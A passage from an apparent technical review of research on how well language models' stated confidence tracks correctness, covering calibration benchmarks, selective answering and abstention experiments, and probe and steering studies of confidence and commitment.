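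Across the six models, 167 wrong answers from the whole folder came with a stated confidence, which was 80% or higher for 120 of them (72%). The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, the 72% fell to about 50%. The models are still overconfident, but probably less so than the original figures suggest.

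Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its confidence before it started work. The model listed 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and gave a probability for each. The researchers removed flawed questions and ones that already had solutions, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

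The ranking was much better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 problems it had given a confidence in the fifties and three of the eight in the eighties. These are small numbers, and the selection of problems probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model picked problems it thought it could solve from a large stock of open problems, so it was more likely to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

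*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether it can solve a question, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns whether a particular answer is right. An operator can use the earlier estimate to decide whether to send the model a question, but only the later one can help decide whether to release its answer.

### Small models at the top of the scale

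Small open models often give almost every answer the same very high confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, and the prompt asked for an answer and a percentage. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, although they were right only 59% to 76% of the time. Two models never gave a confidence below 50%.

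Rescaling such numbers can correct their average but not their ranking. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It states 95% confidence for 92 answers, of which 66 are right, and 80% for the other eight, of which four are right. An operator could read 95% as 72% and 80% as 50%, which would cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.24 to almost zero. But the 92 answers would still share one number, so no formula that uses only that number could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Withholding the other eight would reduce the share of given answers that are wrong from 30% to 28%, but no threshold could reduce it further without rejecting every answer.

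In the seven models Cacioli tested, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683. All seven still failed Cacioli's strict test of whether stated confidence is usable. The test only classifies each number as above or below 50%, so it ignores any difference between 95% and 100%. The result is also specific to one plain prompt and to models that always output the most likely next token.

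Having models express confidence in words did not solve the problem. When Cacioli asked them to choose from ten phrases between "No chance" and "Almost certain", the accuracy of five models fell below 5%. The prompt told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, which may have made them less likely to give an answer at all. The models did have some relevant information, because confidence averaged across models tended to be lower on harder questions.

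### Rewording the request and the answer

Small changes to an instruction hardly affect stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions of a prompt, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the model's stated confidence when its answers had the same meaning. On two question sets, SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about people, places and works), stated confidence typically varied by one or two percentage points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning also changed stated confidence by two points or less.

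Stated confidence changed little even between answers with different meanings. For each question, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence in the most common meaning with the confidence in the rarest. After allowing for variation among answers with the same meaning, the difference averaged three points on SciQ and seven on PopQA. Stability is therefore of little value on its own, since a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would be perfectly stable.

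Larger changes to the request affect stated confidence more than rewording does. Changing the scale, asking for several guesses, or presenting the answer as the user's can shift it, as earlier sections describe. An operator can probably reword a prompt safely, but should retest the model's confidence after changing what the prompt asks for.

Models' confidence is also inconsistent across related questions. Anyone born in Paris was born in France, so "born in France" must be at least as likely as "born in Paris". *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, despite appearing well calibrated. Common methods for reducing calibration error did not make the models more consistent.

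### Hard and easy questions

The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic questions from the American law school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all the models except Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, were underconfident.

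Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one, while its average confidence falls from 90% to 75%. The model is underconfident by 5 points on the easy test and overconfident by 25 on the hard one.

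Michael and colleagues isolated the effect of task difficulty with a test called LifeEval. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. As the margin grew and the task became easier, they tended towards underconfidence.

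In Xia and colleagues' results, question difficulty affected calibration more than ranking. The average ECE of stated confidence was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA, but the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.66. An ECE from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the same model's percentages on harder questions. The hard–easy effect also helps explain why recent models can look well calibrated on ConfidenceBench, where the mathematics is easy for them, while a newer model greatly overestimates its chances on open problems.

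### Reasoning before answering

Models that reason at length before answering are usually better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. This was true even on factual questions, where the two types had similar accuracy, so better answers can't be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the improvement to the model considering alternatives and checking its answer, which lets it adjust its confidence as it reasons. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for models that reason with images.

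LifeEval suggests that reasoning weakens the hard–easy effect. The table compares averages for five reasoning models and six chat models. Its last row shows how much overconfidence grows when the best achievable chance of success falls by 10 percentage points.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
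| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Growth in overconfidence | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The groups are not evenly matched, because the chat models include older and smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 3. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also did much better than its chat model V3, with an ECE of 0.031 against 0.124. The task may favour reasoning, since a model that has learned roughly how death rates rise with age can work out the probability, but it can't work out a partly learned name in the same way.

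More reasoning does not always help. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. The last two scores are too close to separate with three runs. Special prompts also seem to matter less for reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that asking them to think step by step, or to work in several stages, did no better than a basic prompt. It also found that the models' calibration was strongly correlated with their accuracy.

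Small reasoning models can still be badly overconfident. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured three open models before training them to state confidence. All three stated less than 50% confidence for under 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values. One of them, Qwen3-8B, was right 59.3% of the time on eight mathematics benchmarks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.344, and 45.4% of the time on eight general benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.469. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average confidence fell only from about 94% to 92% while its accuracy fell by 14 points.

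Its AUROC was 0.72 on mathematics and 0.66 on the general questions, better than GPT-4's average in 2023, although its ECE was higher on both. Cacioli's seven models also included a small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, even after accounting for question difficulty. Like the other six, it failed the usability test. Reasoning can make a small model's confidence somewhat useful for ranking answers while leaving the percentages far too high.

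Larger size and reasoning both tend to help, but neither guarantees that a model's stated confidence will track correctness. In ConfidenceBench, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in Sánchez's test, stated at least 90% confidence in every answer when it had only the necessary documents. Cacioli's small models did much the same on trivia.

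### Long answers and real decisions

Most of these tests use questions with one short answer that a grader can check. A long report may contain both right and wrong claims, so a single stated confidence of 95% could mean either the chance that every claim is right or the share of claims that are right.

Sánchez used Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the paper, and the model produced accurate tables of results along with three false claims about the study, including a wrong description of what one program did. The true and false parts had the same confident tone. Sánchez detected the errors by questioning inconsistencies in the model's account of the study's design, and then checked the source documents. One incident can't show how common such mixtures are, but a multiple-choice benchmark would not detect them.

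Benchmarks also score confidence after the fact, without anyone having to act on it. Khaitan and colleagues' model attempted all 87 problems, rather than skipping any, and solved nine. They calculated that four of those nine were among the 17 problems to which the model gave at least 75% confidence. Attempting only those 17 would have given a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% on the rest.

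## Experiments on selective answering

An operator can use a model's confidence to withhold doubtful answers in two ways. In the first, the model answers every question and states its confidence, and separate software hides answers whose confidence is below a threshold. In the second, the model decides whether to answer or say "I don't know". Terven and colleagues compared versions of both, using the selector described earlier for the first and models they trained to abstain for the second. But neither design requires training, because a prompt can ask for a confidence score or offer the option of abstaining.

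### Filtering answers about obscure facts

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about little-known subjects. Every question has an answer, so a model that abstains either lacks the answer or has low confidence in it.

A model can achieve a low false-answer rate by abstaining on nearly every question, so the rate alone does not show whether it abstains on the right ones. Zong and colleagues therefore used a two-stage test. The model may say "I don't know", but it must then give its best guess in the same reply. The researchers still count the reply as an abstention, and they use the guess to judge whether abstaining avoided an error or lost a right answer.

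They compared their prompt, I-CALM, with four simpler methods. Two were prompts, one with only the question and one that also told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. The other two were outside filters, which ranked the answers by stated confidence or by token probability and kept the highest-ranked ones, as many as the model answered under I-CALM. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, which did not provide token probabilities. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

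| Method | Coverage | False-answer rate | Right answers shown per 100 questions | Wrong answers shown per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97.0% | 53.3% | 45 | 52 |
| Told to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 23 | 6 |
| Filter by stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 38 | 18 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 36 | 20 |

Filtering by stated confidence removed about 34 wrong answers and about seven right ones per 100 questions. With an error penalty of 1, that raises the score from −6 to +20 points. With a penalty of 3, the filtered answers still score about −16 points, because almost a third of them are wrong and the score is negative whenever more than a quarter are.

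A stricter threshold can fix this. In a related test, Zong and colleagues used a prompt that stated the points for right and wrong answers, and accepted only answers with at least 92% confidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 20% of the questions and got 13% of those wrong. That would earn about 10 points per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost 3 points.

They chose that threshold to keep the false-answer rate below 20% with 95% certainty, using a fifth of the questions as held-out data. When they lowered the target to 10%, no threshold passed with any of the three prompts they tried. They attribute this to the limited held-out data and to a cautious statistical correction for testing many thresholds.

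Filtering helps much less when a model gets few answers right. On SimpleQA-Verified, a refined set of 1,000 hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini got 87.3% wrong without a filter. Keeping only the 73.6% of answers with the highest stated confidence lowered the share of wrong answers among them only to 84.6%. Per 100 questions, the filter cut wrong answers from 87 to 62 and kept 11 of the 13 right ones.

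### Letting the model decide

The I-CALM prompt has three parts. It asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, and it announces one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Rewarding abstention raises the threshold for answering. If a is the reward and L the error penalty, answering pays when

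p ≥ (L + a)/(1 + L)

which is 70% for these payoffs, compared with 50% if abstaining earns nothing.

GPT-5 mini did slightly worse with I-CALM than with the outside filter, as the table shows, but the other two models did better. At the same coverage, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false-answer rate was 32.2% with I-CALM and 33.0% with the filter. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the rates were 51.5% and 57.1%, and filtering by token probability gave 60.5%.

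Zong and colleagues score how well a model chooses which questions to answer by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers shown, then subtracting 1. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. They report that I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the stated-confidence filter. This is the average of an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini, a 16% rise for Gemini and a 78% rise for Llama, so most of the advantage comes from Llama, the weakest model.

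Llama's gain may also be slightly inflated, because a guess that follows "I don't know" may be worse than the answer it would otherwise have given. If so, Llama would have answered correctly in some cases where abstaining appears to have avoided an error. The published rates imply that Llama's answers, including the forced guesses, were right 27% of the time under I-CALM and 30% under the filter's prompt. For GPT-5 mini, the difference was only about one percentage point.

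Removing parts of the prompt changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour in different ways:

| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% |

The payoffs and the principles both made the model more cautious. Asking for a confidence number made it less cautious, but also raised the score for its choice of which questions to answer from 0.30 to 0.44. Stated confidence was therefore useful even though no software compared it with a threshold. The experiment doesn't establish why. The model may have used the number when deciding whether to answer, or a prompt with a space for a number may have encouraged it to answer.

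Without the other parts of I-CALM, the same invitation to say "I don't know" had unpredictable results across models. Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%.

### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested whether models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. In their test, RiskEval, they tell each model that a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses a set number of points, up to 100. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, they used only 128 questions at each penalty.

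At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty does not change the chance that an answer is right. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions on Humanity's Last Exam matched those implied by the penalty and its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Wang and colleagues then told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

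They next applied the rule themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold for the penalty. The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
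| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 0.846 | −0.862 | −0.295 |

The score is normalised utility, which is the average number of points divided by 1 + L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, scores can range from −10/11 (−0.91) for a model that gets everything wrong to 1/11 (0.09) for a perfect model.

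The outside threshold greatly improved every model's score, but all ten filtered scores are still below zero, the score for never answering.

The models' poor calibration explains this result. Their ECEs ranged from 0.474 to 0.846 across the ten models. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. If a model states 95% confidence in 20 answers and only ten are right, all 20 pass the filter, and the model gains ten points and loses 100.

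GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged only 51%, so thresholds of 91% and above probably withheld nearly all its answers. Its filtered score is the closest to zero, but this does not mean that its confidence was the best guide. The large improvements in the table mostly come from answering fewer questions. Wang and colleagues used the confidence numbers as the models stated them, so their results do not show what a filter could achieve after recalibration on held-out questions.

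The filter did better on easier questions, where the models' stated confidence was more accurate. At the high penalties, three models had filtered scores just above zero on GPQA Diamond, and nine of the ten did on GSM8K. The three on GPQA Diamond all had ECEs below 0.1. The filter can also withhold too many answers. GPT-5-nano's figures on GSM8K imply that it was right about 97% of the time but stated only 81% confidence on average, so the outside threshold withheld many right answers and lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002.

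### Why the two experiments differ

Zong and colleagues concluded that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect on selective answering, whereas Wang and colleagues found that announced penalties had little effect. The results differ mainly because the two experiments changed different payoffs. Abstaining earned 0.4 points in Zong and colleagues' I-CALM but always earned zero in Wang and colleagues' RiskEval.

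Zong and colleagues also found that the size of the penalty had little effect. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100 in a prompt without the principles, GPT-5 mini's coverage stayed at 69%, although the threshold for answering rose from 70% to 99.4%. Rewarding abstention did change its behaviour, as the next table shows for the same kind of prompt.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold with no penalty | Coverage | Threshold with a penalty of 1 | Coverage |
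|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.8% | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 90% | 64.8% |

With a penalty of 1, introducing a reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered coverage by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered it by only four more. The model seems to respond to whether abstaining earns anything much more than to how much it earns. This is supported by an extreme case in which "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned one. The model should never have answered, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

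*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the stated threshold. It tested 12 versions of four small open models using Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, under which abstaining earns partial credit equal to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

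One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their own chance of being right. Moon checked this by showing each model one of its answers, stating the probability that it was correct and asking whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0, for ignoring the threshold, to 1, for following it exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on a smaller version of this test, but on ordinary questions, where it was not given the probability, its abstention rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

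The prompts in the two experiments also encouraged different behaviour. I-CALM's prompt tells the model when to say "I don't know" and how to format that reply. RiskEval's basic prompt mentions abstaining only in the scoring rule and then asks for the model's "best answer". Other tests encourage abstention more strongly. For example, one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* lists not answering as a fifth option and warns that some questions may have no correct answer. Comparing abstention rates from such different prompts is therefore a poor way to judge which model is more cautious.

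The tasks may matter too. PopQA asks for single facts, and a model may recognise that a name is unfamiliar. On Humanity's Last Exam, it can reason to a plausible wrong answer without any similar sign that it doesn't know. On GSM8K, the models were usually right, so they had little reason to abstain unless the penalty for a wrong answer was high.

Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason, because both groups report results for GPT-5 mini. (The appendix to *I-CALM* gives the service's identifier for GPT-5.5 instead, but this is probably a mistake, since the model did very badly on SimpleQA-Verified.) However, Zong and colleagues set GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort to the minimum, which may have affected its decisions. Model strength may still matter more generally, since the stronger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment mostly abstained more at higher thresholds, under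 the same kind of rubric that Moon used.

An operator can therefore make a model more cautious through the prompt, but can't rely on the prompt to set a particular threshold. A filter outside the model does reduce coverage as the threshold rises. Moon tested a filter that used recalibrated P(True) rather than stated confidence, and with it the model answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. But when Moon recalibrated the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold, it scored worse than never answering.

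### Questions that have no answer

In all these experiments, a better-informed model could have answered the questions. People also ask questions that nobody can answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

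*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They may lack necessary details, rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on opinion, leave the user's intention unclear or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. They also included answerable questions to check that models did not abstain on everything.

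The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Model size made almost no difference, as the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar scores.

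Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, and found that training them to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. When a question lacked necessary details, the reasoning models often invented them and then solved the problem. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

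This result may not conflict with the studies finding that reasoning models usually state better-calibrated confidence. Those studies used questions with right answers, and *AbstentionBench* did not prompt models for a confidence number. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but gave a definite answer anyway. Prompting them to state their confidence might have brought some of that doubt into the reply, but the benchmark did not test this.

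Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers and uses only questions that have one. In another family of models, abstention fell after a training stage of this kind. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain much more on answerable questions, but it did not solve the problem.

The scores depend on a broad definition of abstention, which includes partial answers and answers with caveats. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

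### Dropping or blurring single claims

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies selective answering to each claim rather than to the whole response, since withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date would waste most of its content. In the paper's example, the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains separate claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth.

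In their method, the model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For any claim below the threshold, it then writes a series of less specific versions and states its confidence in those too. Suppose it gives these figures for Earhart's birth:

| Version of the claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on 24 July 1897 | 60% |
| Born in July 1897 | 75% |
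| Born in 1897 | 90% |

With a threshold of 85%, the software keeps "born in 1897", the most specific version that passes. A simpler filter would have deleted the birth date altogether. If no version passes, the software drops the claim. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

Coverage here means the share of the original information that remains. Goren and colleagues measure a claim's information by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

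information = 1 − ln(number of people who fit the claim) ÷ ln(number of people)

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so changing London to England keeps about 70% of the claim's information.

Researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. When the software made doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them, the share of false claims in GPT-5.2's biographies was 36% lower, averaged over the levels of coverage that both methods reached. Across the five models, the average reduction was 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions.

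Much of this benefit comes simply from allowing vaguer claims. When Goren and colleagues asked the model to revise each doubtful claim, without having it write an ordered series of versions, the results were almost as good. The full method reduced false claims by only a further 7% to 8% on average.

Stated confidence gave a better trade-off between errors and information than token probabilities or P(True) did. This supports the argument that token probabilities are least suitable for long, freely worded answers. Goren and colleagues also put the threshold in the prompt and asked the model to adjust its own level of detail. As in the experiments with short answers, this did not give useful control over the trade-off.

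The method still depends on the model's stated confidence, so a false claim stays if the model is very confident in it. The software could also remove more detail than necessary, because models sometimes state less confidence in a vaguer claim than in the specific one, as described earlier.

The fact-checking may also favour vague claims. Another model searched Wikipedia for evidence and counted a claim as wrong if it found none. An obscure but true date could therefore count as an error, while the year alone might pass. On 500 claims that people had checked, 92% of the claims this model accepted were correct, and it accepted 91% of the correct claims.

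A more reliable answer can be less useful if it omits the detail the reader wanted. Human and model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, but the strength of that preference varied between models. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to attach a confidence number to every statement in a long answer, so that readers can decide which uncertain details to accept.

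## Interventions that test what stated confidence reports

When a model states 85% confidence that a robe needs 3 bolts, the number may estimate how likely the answer is to be right. It may instead reflect how readily the model produces that answer, regardless of the evidence for it. Or it may only imitate the way people write about confidence, as Xiong and colleagues suspected when they saw so many multiples of five.

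Researchers can test what stated confidence reports by checking what it predicts. If it estimates correctness, it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, it should predict whether the model keeps an answer it could withdraw. If it is only a copied phrase, it should predict neither correctness nor whether the model keeps its answer.

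Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a text. In steering, they add a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Steering a model towards abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment in four phases. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, models had to pick one of the four. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it using other questions. They then showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases to express its confidence. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with abstaining added as a fifth option.

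GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When a fifth option let it abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. The share of its answers that were wrong fell only from 36% to 31%, and with a one-point penalty for each error, abstaining would have lowered its score from 27 to 17 points per 100 questions. Even so, the token probability from the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

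The third phase used steering on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. From questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers took 25 on which it clearly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly did. They subtracted the model's average activations on the second group from those on the first to get a direction. On new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 7.0% when they added this direction at full strength, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

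This is good evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the direction may simply encode a tendency to abstain. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the answer options, and 26% from a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision. But Gemma always picked the most likely option, so a shift in probability towards abstaining is almost the same as a decision to abstain.

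In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage. Models abstained more often as this threshold rose, whereas the penalties in RiskEval barely changed how often models abstained. The models still followed the instruction loosely. The researchers estimated that when GPT-4o's token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The threshold hardly affected how often Gemma abstained until the researchers switched to the most effective of 20 paraphrases of the prompt.

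The steering direction came from token probabilities, so steering did not directly test stated confidence. To examine stated confidence, the researchers compared how well it and token probabilities, the two signals from the first phase, predicted abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma and two other open models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Adding either signal to the other improved the predictions, and the correlation between them was only 0.32 to 0.43. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore contained information about whether the models would abstain that had little to do with whether they were right.

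### Evidence for an answer and readiness to give it

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), which has the same lead author as the earlier study, examined this difference directly. Models first answered questions and stated their confidence, with no mention of abstention. They then saw each answer again and decided whether to commit to it, by showing it to an imaginary user, or to abstain.

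The table gives AUROCs for four models that answered SimpleQA questions without reasoning first. The AUROC for the decision is the chance that an answer the model committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld.

| Model | Stated percentage: correctness | Stated percentage: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
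| Qwen 3 235B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In all four models, the stated percentage predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, and token probabilities predicted correctness better than the stated percentage did. The contrast is less clear for GPT-4o and Gemma 3, whose token probabilities also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness. On MMLU-Pro, the harder exam benchmark, token probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

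This gap does not prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model committed to every answer for which it stated at least 80% confidence, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly it tracked correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, which in effect compares answers with the same token probability but different stated confidence.

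Stated confidence was measured with ten phrases. The part of it unrelated to token probability still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 over the four models and two benchmarks, but did not predict correctness, with a median of 0.49. The part of token probability unrelated to stated confidence predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness. Kumaran concludes that token probabilities mostly reflect the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence also reflects a separate readiness to commit to it.

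This test cannot exclude a simpler explanation, that what Kumaran calls readiness is a persistent mistake about correctness. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the leftover noise would predict neither correctness nor the decision, but that holds only if the noise disappears before the model decides. If a model overrates the answer "2.5 bolts" both when it states its confidence and when it decides, the error makes it state a high number and commit to the answer. The error then predicts the decision without predicting correctness. Both prompts also show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, which may strengthen the link between stated confidence and the decision.

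The main prompt told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but its stated confidence still predicted its decisions better than correctness.

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. Across four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16. But token probabilities were no longer consistently better than stated confidence at predicting correctness. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where token probabilities were available. This is probably because, as described earlier, the answer's token probability reveals little once the model's reasoning has settled on that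 answer.

### Activations after the answer

Kumaran next trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered a SimpleQA question, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. Another predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The second probe reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, so most of this signal depends on the options and the answer.

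The two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

For the steering test, Kumaran computed a direction from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. The direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both stated confidence and token probability.

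The model may derive both the stated number and the decision from the same internal state, so the experiment does not show that the number itself causes the decision. The result also comes from only one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, too similar for Kumaran to steer with each one separately.

### Perpendicular directions in smaller models

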